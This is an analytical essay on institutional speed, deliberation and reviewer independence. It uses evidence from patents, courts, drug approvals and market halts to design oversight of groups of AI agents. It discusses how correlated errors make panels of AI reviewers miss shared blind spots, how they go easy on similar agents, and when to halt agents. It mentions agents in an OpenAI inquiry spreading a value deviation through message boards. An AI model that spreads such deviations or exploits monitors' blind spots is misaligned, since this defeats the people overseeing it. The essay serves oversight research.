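Step 4 of the argument is that institutions are slow because they deliberate and because the people who decide are independent. If the part about deliberation is true, an institution should make worse decisions when it has less time per case. Promotions, deadlines and sudden increases in cases have cut the time available in several institutions, and researchers have compared the decisions made with more time and with less.

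### The parts of deliberation

Deliberation has five parts, and each prevents a different error. Notice tells people that a decision is coming, so that anyone who could correct the facts has a chance to do so. Gathering evidence keeps the decision from resting on whatever information was easiest to get. A reply lets the accused, or the side that stands to lose, point out what the investigators misread. Written reasons make the decision-maker connect the evidence to the result and let a later reader find the step that went wrong. Time to reconsider lets people catch what they missed at first, as the outside investigators did on their third visit to OpenAI.

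Having to give reasons matters most when people are rushed. *Abandoning Deportation Adjudication*, a *Stanford Law Review* article, describes US immigration courts where officials face pressure to hurry, even if that means ignoring important evidence or relying on biased rules of thumb. The federal courts that review their work require them to show that they considered the relevant evidence, which is hard for an official who never opened a document.

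Waiting in a queue prevents none of these errors, because nobody is reading the case. New evidence may turn up by luck, but witnesses also forget things and records disappear. Some people with weak cases give up while they wait, and so do some with strong ones.

### Patent examiners with half the hours

Before the US Patent Office grants a patent, an examiner searches for earlier inventions and decides whether the invention is new and not obvious. An applicant may wait several years for the decision, but the examiner spends only 19 hours on the case on average. Frakes and Wasserman (2014), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, made use of the fact that each promotion up the office's pay scale cuts an examiner's time per application by 10–15%. In artificial intelligence, one of the most complex fields, an examiner gets 45.1 hours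 at the lowest grade in the study and 23.4 at the highest.

Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 patent examiners through 1.4 million applications filed from March 2001 and decided by July 2012. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, so promoted examiners shouldn't have received easier ones. As promotions halved their hours per application, the same examiners' grant rates rose by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on the method of calculation. The overall grant rate was 68%, and Frakes and Wasserman estimate that it would be about 14 percentage points lower if every examiner had the lowest grade's hours.

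The slow checks suffered. To reject an invention as obvious, an examiner must piece together several earlier documents, and such rejections made up a smaller share of the total after each promotion to a higher grade. Examiners also found for themselves a smaller share of the earlier work cited in the patents they granted.

Examiners promoted to the top two levels also get less supervision, which may explain part of the increase. But grant rates rose at the earlier promotions too, where formal supervision stayed the same. They also tended to jump at a promotion and then fall as examiners spent years at the new grade, which doesn't look like examiners growing lax with age. A more serious gap is that nobody re-examined the extra patents to see whether they were invalid. The evidence for invalidity is indirect. Patents granted by examiners with less time were renewed less often by their owners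 and generally cited less by later patents.

The law presumes that an application deserves a patent, so an examiner who can't state a reason for refusal has to grant it. A shortage of time therefore leads to more unjustified grants than unjustified refusals.

Even so, the time a good examination takes doesn't explain why applicants wait years. Doubling the average of 19 hours per case would add about half a working week if the office hired enough examiners, but with the same staff it would make the queue much longer.

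### Appeal courts with too many cases

In February 2002 the US attorney general promised to clear a backlog of some 56,000 deportation cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, which is part of the Justice Department. The board began letting one member, instead of three, decide most cases, and issued more than half of its decisions without explanation. Its output doubled almost at once, and a larger share of the people who lost went on to the federal appeals courts. Most of them lived in areas covered by the Second Circuit, which includes New York, or the Ninth, which covers the West Coast. Each court's caseload rose by more than 40%, and Congress added no judges.

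*Lightened Scrutiny* (Huang, 2011) studied civil appeals in these two courts, such as contract and copyright disputes. These cases had nothing to do with deportation, so any change in their results probably came from the judges' workload. Between 1999 and 2001, the Second Circuit reversed the lower court, at least in part, in about 10% of civil appeals, and the Ninth in about 13%. Three years into the surge, both rates had fallen by about four percentage points, while the rate in the other regional courts stayed roughly flat.

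The Second Circuit had already gone through something similar. By early 1998 five of its 13 judgeships were vacant, and its reversal rate fell. The rate recovered once the Senate confirmed new judges. Politics is an unlikely cause, since the departures and the new appointments both increased the share of judges chosen by Democratic presidents, while the reversal rate fell and then rose.

If the appeals hadn't changed, about 4% of people who appealed during the surge lost cases they would previously have won. But this doesn't prove that the courts made more mistakes. Huang points out that a hurried appeal court may do well to trust the trial judge, because rushing a closer review could introduce new errors. Richard Posner, an appeal judge who once suspected that heavy caseloads left errors uncorrected, wrote in 2006 that the courts had absorbed the increase "relatively painlessly", with shorter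 hearings and fewer published opinions. However, he had no measurements of quality to support this impression.

As with patents, the shortage of time favoured the result that takes less work. Another appeal judge, Ruggero Aldisert, warned that courts sometimes uphold a ruling because reversing it requires a long, researched opinion. Similarly, if reviewers of AI agents have to justify stopping a test, they will tend to let it run when they are short of time, as happened at OpenAI in June 2026. OpenAI's new rule makes a pause the default, so reviewers in a hurry will tend to pause the test instead.

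The deportation board saved time by not giving reasons and by using fewer members, but some of the work it avoided moved to the federal courts, which harmed people with unrelated disputes. CGRS (2026), a refugee law centre's comment opposing a new US rule on the board's procedures, predicts that the rule will also harm the federal appeal courts.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to decide most applications by a deadline. By 2008 it promised to decide 90% of applications within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

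In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved shortly before the deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. A severe problem meant that the maker withdrew the drug or that it received a "black box" warning, the strongest kind on a US label. The FDA then found mistakes in the data. Carpenter admitted to missing four or five warnings but replied that many were missing from the agency's own records too. The corrected rates were 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% of the 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

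That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few more corrections could change the result a lot. The design is also weaker than the one used for patents, because nobody randomly assigned drugs to the last weeks before a deadline. Reviewers may take longer over drugs that are harder to judge, and those drugs may cause more problems however long the review lasts.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more data. They found that decisions pile up before deadlines and linked the last-minute approvals to more safety problems. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli disputed their analysis in *Time Enough for Safety*. Nardinelli is an FDA economist, so neither side is neutral. The pile-up is easier to believe than the effect on safety, which is plausible but unproven.

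In a passage from their 2008 paper quoted by *Psychiatric Times*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn argue that the agency could review drugs just as efficiently, without the added risk, by relying more on staff and less on deadlines. They did not recommend going back to open-ended reviews.

### The detained fast track

In the early 2000s the British government began to detain some asylum seekers while it decided their claims quickly, under a system called the Detained Fast Track. Those it refused could appeal to a tribunal, but under special rules with very short time limits. They had seven days from the refusal to present an appeal, according to a summary of the later court case, *The Lord Chancellor v Detention Action*. *Fast Track Rules Judicial Review*, a paper from Migration Watch UK, which campaigns for lower immigration, counts seven working days from the notice of appeal to the hearing.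 By either count, a detainee had about a week to instruct a lawyer, collect evidence (sometimes from the country they had fled) and answer the government's reasons for refusal.

Courts had earlier found the fast track lawful, but Legal Action Group's *Speed kills* explains that some of the assumptions behind those rulings no longer held after changes in policy and operation. Detention Action, a charity that supports people in immigration detention, challenged the appeal rules. On 12 June 2015 the High Court struck them down as "structurally unfair", mainly because of the short timetable, according to the summary in the European Database of Asylum Law. Ministers suspended the whole fast track on 2 July, as Detention Action's *Further defeat for government over Fast Track asylum process* (2015) records, and on 29 July the Court of Appeal dismissed the government's appeal.

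Lord Dyson, who gave the leading judgment, wrote that "only the highest standards of fairness will suffice" in asylum appeals. He found the time limits so tight that a significant number of people would have no fair chance to present their cases. The court did not object to speed as an aim. New Law Journal's *Immigration* (2015) summarises the fault in the rules as a failure to balance speed and fairness properly.

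No one counted how many appeals the tribunal had decided wrongly, so the case provides only a legal judgment about risk. It does show that the timetable cut into the time for evidence and reply, though notice still arrived on time and the tribunal still gave decisions. A judge can't weigh a medical report that doctors have not yet written, and a wrong refusal could send someone back to persecution, a harm that no later ruling can fully undo.

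The courts that heard the challenge were also quick. The High Court gave permission for it on 6 March 2015, according to the judgment published by the National Archives, and ruled 14 weeks later. The Court of Appeal ruled 47 days after that. Lawyers for both sides argued the case, and the judges gave full written reasons. The dispute was about whether the rules were lawful, so it didn't depend on evidence about any one person, which takes time to gather.

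### Faster decisions without visible harm

The drug figures look different over the whole period than in the last weeks before each deadline. The US General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, reported in 2002 that safety problems had led companies to withdraw 3.1% of the drugs approved from 1985 to 1992 and 3.5% of those approved from 1993 to 2000. The difference is small enough to be chance, although reviews had become much shorter. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to new drugs was equivalent to gaining 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that drugs later withdrawn had taken no more than 56,000. The larger figures are rough because they were converted from economic gains.

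Both findings could be true. The fees paid for more reviewers, who could have shortened the wait without spending less effort on each drug. The deadline could still have done harm by rushing the decisions made just before it.

People also adapt to having less time. Patent examiners who had spent nine years or more at the highest grade granted about seven percentage points fewer applications than when they first reached it, though their hours had not increased. Frakes and Wasserman suggest that they learned to prepare rejections more efficiently. A study that measures only the first months after a speed-up may therefore overstate the lasting harm.

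### The case for staying slow

Some writers defend slowness for reasons other than the accuracy of individual decisions. Stewart Brand, an American writer on technology, proposed in *The Clock of the Long Now* (1999) that a durable society has layers that change at different speeds. From fastest to slowest, they are fashion, commerce, infrastructure, governance, culture and nature. The fast layers experiment, and the slow ones keep what has worked and limit the damage from failed experiments. Brand's example of failure is the Soviet Union, whose planners forced the pace of five-year plans on commerce and art, cutting themselves off from new ideas.

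On this view, a court that moved as fast as the businesses it regulates would lose the steadiness that makes it useful. The same could be said of institutions for agents. If a rule changed every time a deviation appeared, agents would have nothing stable to follow. A rule-maker who reacted strongly to old reports could also make the spread of a deviation worse, as the calculations on delayed correction showed.

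Brand's scheme is a way of looking at societies, though, and he doesn't measure how slow any layer needs to be. It also supports changing rules slowly better than it supports deciding cases slowly. A journal that retracts a paper applies a standard that may not have changed for years, and retracting the paper within a month wouldn't make that standard less stable. When the British courts ruled on the fast track, they relied on a long-settled principle of fairness and still decided within weeks.

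In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), the political theorist William Scheuerman argues that the classic separation of powers gave each branch of government its own relation to time. Legislators debate at length and make general rules for the future, judges look back at what has already happened, and the executive is supposed to act quickly in the present. When society speeds up, laws go out of date sooner and events seem to demand immediate answers, so power drifts to the executive. Scheuerman looks for ways to adapt deliberative institutions to a faster setting rather than slow everything down.

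The two immigration cases fit his account. In the United States, the attorney general set the pace and the courts had to cope with the result. In Britain, the government was the opposing side in every fast-track appeal, and one of its ministers had approved the timetable. Hurry there raised the risk of mistakes and also weakened the people challenging the state. An AI company that sets the deadline for an inquiry into its own agents is in a similar position.

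### Who gains from delay

One objection is that delay protects whoever benefits from the error. *The Lancet* took twelve years to fully retract Wakefield's paper on the MMR vaccine. The owner of an invalid patent can charge other businesses for using the invention until someone defeats the patent in court. People in that position have a strong reason to ask for extensions and contest each step, and procedures meant to give them a fair hearing let them do so.

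But some also benefit from speed, as the fast track showed. Who gains from a delay depends mainly on what stays in force while the case is open. An asylum seeker with a weak claim gains time in the country, while one with a strong claim who is locked up loses more freedom each week. At OpenAI in June, delay favoured the agents because the test kept running.

The reply therefore shows that waiting is not in itself a safeguard, but it is much less effective as an objection to giving the weaker side the time it needs to answer.

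### Which parts need the clock to run

Writing reasons and searching existing records take work but little elapsed time. More staff can do both sooner if the cases can be divided among them. Sending notice takes almost no time, but a notice is of little use to someone who can't reach a lawyer.

Replying to an accusation takes time because the person replying has to find help, understand the accusation and obtain documents from others. Some evidence doesn't exist yet when a case begins. Doctors have to examine an asylum seeker before they can write a report, scientists have to repeat an experiment, and a rare side effect may appear only after many thousands of people have taken a drug. Adding reviewers doesn't make that evidence arrive much sooner. It can replace some of the time needed for reconsideration, since a fresh reader can do some of what a week's distance would do for the original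 one.

Investigating agents involves less waiting than investigating people, because the logs usually exist already and an agent can answer a question about its conduct in seconds, although the answer may be unreliable. The people who run the agents still need time to reply, and evidence of whether a deviation will recur doesn't exist until agents run again. At OpenAI, new message boards appeared only after the tests had resumed.

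## What independence adds, and how many reviewers are really separate

The other half of step 4 is the claim that independence makes institutions slow. It takes them time to find a reviewer who had no part in the original mistake, and more time to find several. How much of that time they could save depends on which kind of independence they need.

### Two kinds of independence

Reviewers are institutionally independent if the party under review has no control over them, and statistically independent if their mistakes are unrelated. They can have either kind of independence without the other.

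In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven developers the same 1,000 questions about the meaning of short texts. The errors of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a correlation of 0.59, on a scale where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means errors on exactly the same questions. If one of these rival companies used its model to check the other's agents, the review would be institutionally independent but would probably miss many of the same things.

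For the reverse case, suppose a company's agents have a value deviation, and the company hires three unconnected reviewers to check for one. Each reviewer is right 70% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, but the company decides which report to publish. The chance that at least one reviewer wrongly clears the agents is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and with five reviewers it is 83%. Statistical independence helps the company here, because reviewers who err separately give it more chances of a favourable report. If the company had to publish all three reports and accept the majority's verdict, that verdict would be right 78% of the time.

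The outside inquiry into OpenAI's agents was weak on both counts, because OpenAI set its terms and an OpenAI model did much of the reading.

Institutional independence adds delay mostly before the review begins. The outside investigators arrived nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. An institution could avoid most of that wait by appointing reviewers and settling their access in advance. Outsiders also have more to learn than insiders, and at OpenAI they needed return visits to get a reasonably complete set of records. Advance preparation would save less time on this work.

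### Nineteen votes, or about nine

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed how combining independent votes makes a panel more reliable. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each panel member independently picks the right one with the same probability, which is above one half. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the panel grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time on a panel of three, 90% on a panel of nine and about 96.7% on a panel of 19.

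The theorem also implies that adding reviewers makes the majority less accurate on questions that mislead most reviewers. If 19 reviewers are each right only 40% of the time, their majority is right about 19% of the time.

Nineteen votes are often more than a case needs. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed a way for inspectors to check goods one at a time and stop once the evidence was strong enough, instead of always checking a fixed number. Reviewers' votes can be collected the same way. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time is 7/3 times as likely to vote for the right answer as for the wrong one, so each vote multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 7/3. Votes on opposite sides cancel, so only the lead matters. If the two answers start at even odds, a lead of four votes gives odds of (7/3)⁴, about 30 to 1, or a 96.7% probability that the leading answer is right.

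A panel that stops when one answer leads by four votes is thus right as often as a panel of 19, but needs about 9.3 votes on average. Each vote adds an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 votes to the right answer's lead. When voting stops, that lead averages 4 × (0.967 − 0.033), or 3.74, because the wrong answer is four votes ahead in a few cases. Dividing 3.74 by 0.4 gives the average number of votes. A quarter of cases end after four votes, and about 7% need 20 or more.

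This halves the work without losing accuracy, as long as the votes are independent. It can lengthen the wait, though, because nineteen reviewers who start together finish about as soon as one would, while nine who work in turn take nine times as long. To shorten the wait, an institution can ask four reviewers at once and then add two at a time. A lead of four can only occur after an even number of votes, so this still averages 9.3 votes and takes fewer than four rounds on average. A journal or court that is short of reviewers gains the most, since each case occupies half as many people and the queue moves faster.

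### What shared mistakes do to the count

Averaging several opinions helps because separate mistakes partly cancel. For n independent reviewers, the variance of the average (a measure of its random error) is 1/n of a single reviewer's. If the errors of each pair have a correlation of r, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The panel is then worth only as many independent reviewers as

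n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With a correlation of r = 0.5, 100 reviewers count as 100 / 50.5, or about two, independent reviewers. A thousand would also count as about two, because the number can never exceed 1/r.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, point out that this effective number measures lost information and doesn't predict how often a majority is right. Suppose each reviewer is right 70% of the time. In half of all cases something leads them all to the same verdict, and in the other half they judge independently, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5. A panel of 100 is right 70% of the time in the first half of cases and almost always in the second, or 85% overall. That is better than five independent reviewers would do, although the panel's effective number is about two.

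This accuracy is still far below the near-certainty that Condorcet's theorem gives for 100 independent votes, and stopping early makes the mistake of assuming independence harder to see. In the same example, the first four votes agree in 62% of cases. Anyone who assumed independence would then put the odds at 30 to 1 and stop, but these verdicts are right only 75% of the time. Overall, the panel would use fewer than seven votes per case and seem very efficient, but it would be right 83% of the time instead of 97%.

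Several copies of one model come close to being a single reviewer. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, had 28 language models approve or reject claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions. When they asked the same model several times, its votes were nearly identical, and a majority of three such votes was barely better than a single vote.

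They also give a formula for the error that remains however large a panel becomes:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

Here p is each member's accuracy, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ρ is the correlation between members' underlying judgements before they turn them into yes-or-no votes. This correlation is usually higher than r for the same votes. Li and Hai measured an average ρ of about 0.6 for openly available models from different families. If each member is right 70% of the time, even an unlimited panel with that correlation is wrong about 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a single member.

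Copies are useful for dividing up work. A hundred copies can read a hundred transcripts in the time one copy takes to read one. But if all hundred read the same transcript and vote on it, the institution gets little more than one opinion.

### How much models' errors overlap

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public collections of multiple-choice tests. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one collection, versus one-third by chance, and 42% of the time on the other, versus 13% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so people's mistakes would probably also coincide more often than chance, and these figures alone don't show that models are unusually alike. More worryingly, more accurate models shared more errors, even when they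 came from different companies and had different designs. Models from the same company also shared more errors.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that removes the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. They compared each model only with models of similar ability from other developers. They also had nine models grade the answers of 39 others. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the graded models' accuracy. An AI reviewer may therefore be lenient with agents that resemble it, as the GPT-5.6 Sol reviewers in the OpenAI inquiry seemed to be.

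In Kohli's experiment, the errors of the nine models had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. Its majority was right 72% of the time, compared with 94% in a simulation where the models had the same individual error rates but voted independently. The best single model scored 71.8%, so the other eight added almost nothing. All nine agreed on 319 questions and were wrong on 9% of those, though unanimous mistakes would have been almost impossible if their errors were independent. Better weighting of the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulated independent voters, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

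Larger panels hardly help. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 models counted as about two votes on similar questions. The number depends on what the panel is for. The same models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 people when judged on how well they reproduced the spread of opinion among 100 people.

Both studies used questions on which people often disagree, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings. But this explains little of the result, because Kohli's panel still counted as only 2.7 independent votes on the questions where at least 80% of people agreed.

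Hossain and colleagues asked newer models which of two answers was better. On a general test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. On a second test, taken from data for safety training, their average accuracy was 71% and the correlation was 0.60. Of all these tests, the second comes closest to judging an agent's conduct, and the models' majority vote was right 68% of the time on it, slightly less often than the average model.

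| Panel | Members | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Models from seven developers (Kohli) | 9 | 2.0–2.5 |
| Large mixed panel (Li and colleagues) | 32 | 2.0–2.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| Those three and three Gemini models (Hossain and colleagues) | 6 | 1.9–2.0 |
| Those six and five weaker open models (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.1–3.8 |

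A majority vote can also reject correct answers that some members give. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority answer was correct on 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Agreement between models can still be good evidence on some tasks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that agreement among separately trained models can pick out correct answers to reasoning problems better than models trained to grade each step. One likely reason is that a calculation can go wrong in many ways, so two models that both fail rarely reach the same wrong number. But a yes-or-no question, such as whether an agent deviated, has only one wrong answer, so any two reviewers who get it wrong will agree. An institution might learn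 more from a panel by asking for something specific, such as which message started the deviation, though none of these studies tested that on agents' conduct.

### Seeing one another's answers

The models in these panels made overlapping errors even though they never saw one another's votes. When reviewers can see what others think, their views may become even more alike.

In the best-known experiment on this, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) let human participants revise their estimates of various facts after learning what others had estimated (*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*). The estimates moved closer together, but the group's collective estimate did not become more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that people shift towards the most common values, so a group that starts out biased agrees more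 closely on a value that may be far from the truth.

But seeing other people's answers can help individuals. In one game in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, players in groups of six estimated a proportion, then revised it after seeing the others' estimates. The median error fell from 11.9 points out of 100 to 10.0 and then 9.8. This is compatible with the findings of Lorenz and colleagues, because a person with a poor first guess gains by moving towards the others even if the group's average doesn't improve.

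Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people to explain why studies of social influence contradict one another. They found that the effect of social influence depends on both how centralised the network is and how the first estimates are distributed, taken together. A rule that reviewers should never talk would therefore go too far, and would also prevent the exchange of evidence that deliberation depends on.

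### Sealed verdicts, different models and human members

Reviewers can judge a case independently and still discuss it afterwards if each one records a verdict before seeing anyone else's. Törnberg proposes this for journals run by AI agents, along with choosing reviewers from different operators and model families, but he has not tested either idea. Recording verdicts first takes almost no time and makes it possible to see who changed their mind.

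But sealing votes only stops reviewers from picking up errors from one another. It doesn't remove errors that models share from the start or opinions that the evidence may contain. In the OpenAI inquiry, the message-board approvals that swayed one AI reviewer were part of the records under review, so a sealed vote would not have hidden them.

Choosing models from different developers adds only a little independence. In Kohli's panel, pairs from the same developer had error correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different developers averaged 0.39. When Kohli kept only the best model from each developer, the effective number of independent reviewers fell from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard questions.

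Hossain and colleagues got more from mixing strong and weak models, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five weaker open models to six strong ones doubled the effective number of reviewers on the general test, from 1.9 to 3.8, and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90% to 91.5%. But GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 did better without them, at 93.3%. On the safety test, where the strong models had little advantage, the mixed panel was the most accurate of those tested, at 71.3%. Weaker reviewers seem worth adding when they are nearly as accurate as the strong ones. An institution can find this out only by testing them on cases with known answers.

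Li and colleagues reached a similar result by starting with panels of the five or seven most accurate models and replacing at most two models in each. The best replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd on their own, and the models they replaced ranked between first and sixth. By one measure the panels became 25–56% more diverse, and their accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Some of that gain may be luck, because the search compared thousands of panels on the same questions.

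A panel's voting rule is easier to change than its members. Li and Hai set the number of approvals needed according to how serious each kind of mistake was and how much the models' errors overlapped. This reduced errors, weighted by seriousness, by about 16% compared with a simple majority, and more than four-fifths of the gain came from considering seriousness. If wrongly clearing an agent is much worse than wrongly stopping one, the panel should require more than a simple majority to clear it.

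Human panel members may add more independence than models do. Kohli estimates that ten people answering the same questions would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The comparison favors people because it treats the majority of 100 human answers as correct, so mistakes that most people make aren't counted, and because it assumes that human voters are interchangeable. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would do better.

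People are also the slowest members of any such panel, so an institution would be tempted to call on them only when the models disagree. In Kohli's data, the models disagreed on 681 of the 1,000 questions, which included about 250 of the majority's 280 errors. People would have to examine two-thirds of the cases and would still miss the other 29 errors, where all nine models agreed on the same wrong answer. A deviation that the reviewing models shared with the agents would probably fall in that group. If people also checked a random tenth of the unanimous verdicts, they could expect to find about three of the 29 errors. Most would remain, but the check would reveal that the models shared a blind spot.

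## Temporary holds and built-in delays

A temporary hold quickly and reversibly halts an activity until a slower procedure reaches a final decision. Because the hold stops the harm in the meantime, reviewers can take as long as they need. Stock exchanges, courts, journals and blockchains all use some version of temporary holds, and several researchers want to use them on groups of AI agents.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

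On 6 May 2010, a fall in US share prices suddenly steepened. The Dow Jones index was down about 3.9% at 2:42 p.m. and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes, according to Senate testimony by Schapiro (2010), who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

Much of the pressure came from the E-Mini, a contract for betting on the future level of the S&P 500 share index. One firm's program was trying to sell 75,000 of these contracts at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. It had sold about 35,000, worth $1.9 billion, when software at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped all E-Mini trading at 2:45:28. During the five-second pause, some of the pressure to sell eased and more buyers came in, and prices stabilised when trading resumed, according to the official report, as quoted by Mother Jones (2010).

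The official explanation took far longer. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission's page *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the preliminary findings to 18 May and the final ones to 30 September, 147 days after the crash. The exchange's software could act without an explanation because it only had to detect that waiting orders were about to push the price down too far.

According to SEC staff slides (2010), prices began to rebound at the time of the five-second pause. This is one event without a comparison, so prices may have been about to turn anyway. The pause also did not address the cause. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the firm's program kept selling until 2:51, even though the market was rising by then, and a second crisis hit individual shares from 2:45. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that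 an advisory committee later judged that the pause had worked well but that five seconds could be too short after major news.

A market can recover during a pause because new buyers may arrive, but a group of agents that restarts with the same notes and messages will probably carry on as before. In the experiment by Das and colleagues, a harmful note often still worked after 100 unrelated sessions. Someone therefore has to change something while the agents are stopped.

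### Market halts since then

The United States already had market-wide trading halts during the flash crash of May 2010, but that late in the afternoon only a 20% fall would have triggered them, and prices fell by less than 10%. In June the SEC approved a rule that stopped trading in a single stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). Price bands have since replaced that rule. According to the brokerage TD Ameritrade, the SEC approved the bands in 2012, and they block trades at prices too far from a stock's average over the previous five minutes.

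| Market | What sets off the halt | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US, one share | Price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | 5 minutes |
| US, all shares | S&P 500 down 7% or 13% in a day | 15 minutes (none after 3:25 p.m.) |
| US, all shares | S&P 500 down 20% | Rest of the day |
| South Korea, program trading only | Main share futures down 5% for a minute | 5 minutes |
| South Korea, all shares | Index down 8% or 15% | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |
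| South Korea, all shares | Index down 20% | Rest of the day |

US exchanges halted the whole market on four days in March 2020, but prices kept falling until later that month. South Korea's exchange stopped trading on 15 October 2026 for the ninth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Tech rout triggers trading halt for KOSPI stocks for 20 minutes* (2026). Investors doubted that the boom in AI shares would last, and a 20-minute halt gave them no reason to change their minds.

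The Korean rules include a milder hold, called a sidecar, which stops only program trading and leaves people free to trade. The Korea Times' *KRX activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes one that lasted five minutes on 20 November. Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026) reports that on 28 July the exchange used sidecars early in the morning but still had to stop all trading in its main market soon afterwards.

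### A judge's rule for acting early

A short trading halt does little damage, so an exchange can set a fixed trigger and accept some false alarms. When a hold can do serious harm, someone has to weigh that risk against the risk of not imposing it. US judges do this when they consider a preliminary injunction, an order that binds a party until the trial.

In June 1985 Hospital Products, a small maker of surgical staplers, announced to dealers that American Hospital Supply was no longer its distributor. The distributor sued. By 8 July, a month after the announcement, it had an injunction that kept the contract in force until trial. The appeal court upheld the order, and Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, wrote that a judge in this position should choose whichever course minimises the cost of being mistaken. The judge should grant the injunction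 only if

P × H(refuse) > (1 − P) × H(grant)

Here P is the probability that the party asking for the order will win at trial. H(refuse) is the harm that party suffers if the judge wrongly refuses the order, and H(grant) is the harm the other side suffers if the judge wrongly grants it. Both include only irreparable harm, meaning harm that the final judgment can't repair. A party with a 40% chance of winning should therefore get the order if wrongly refusing it would do more than 1.5 times as much irreparable harm as wrongly granting it.

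Posner offered the formula as a summary of the test that courts already used, and conceded that judges usually can't put numbers on these quantities. But in *Ball Memorial Hospital, Inc. v. Mutual Hospital Insurance*, also in the Seventh Circuit, a concurring judge called it a novel "sliding scale". He reported criticism that the formula, together with stricter review on appeal, virtually abolished trial judges' customary discretion, and he noted that the court had since reaffirmed the traditional standards. The dispute is mainly about how much freedom trial judges should have, so it matters less to a company deciding when to stop its own agents.

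### When to halt a group of agents

The rule works for agents if P is the probability that an alert reflects a real deviation. Rearranged, the rule is to halt when P is greater than the harm of a needless halt divided by the sum of that harm and the harm of waiting.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents that share a record, and a monitor flags four of them. Finding out whether something is wrong will take six hours. Stopping the whole group for that time would cost $60,000 in lost work. If the deviation is real and the agents keep running, each further agent it reaches will cost $1,000 to repair. With logistic growth, the certainty the company needs depends heavily on the doubling time:

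| Doubling time | Affected agents after six hours | Harm of waiting | Certainty needed to halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 8 | $4,000 | 94% |
| 2 hours | 31 | $27,000 | 69% |
| 1 hour | 204 | $200,000 | 23% |
| 30 minutes | 943 | $939,000 | 6% |

If a deviation spreads slowly, the company should halt the group only when it is nearly sure the deviation is real. If the deviation doubles every half hour, as the number of contributors to OpenAI's July message board did at first, a 6% chance that it is real is enough to justify a halt. The company would then have to accept that most of its halts will be unnecessary, since about 94 of every 100 alerts at that level are false.

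A faster investigation weakens the case for a halt. If checking takes one hour instead of six, a halt costs $10,000 and a deviation that doubles hourly reaches only four more agents. The company then needs 71% certainty instead of 23% to justify a halt, so it can usually leave the agents running while it investigates.

All these figures depend on the doubling time and the probability assigned to an alert, and at present the company would be guessing at both. A rough guess is often enough to decide, though, when the threshold is as low as 6% or as high as 94%.

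### A warning on a paper

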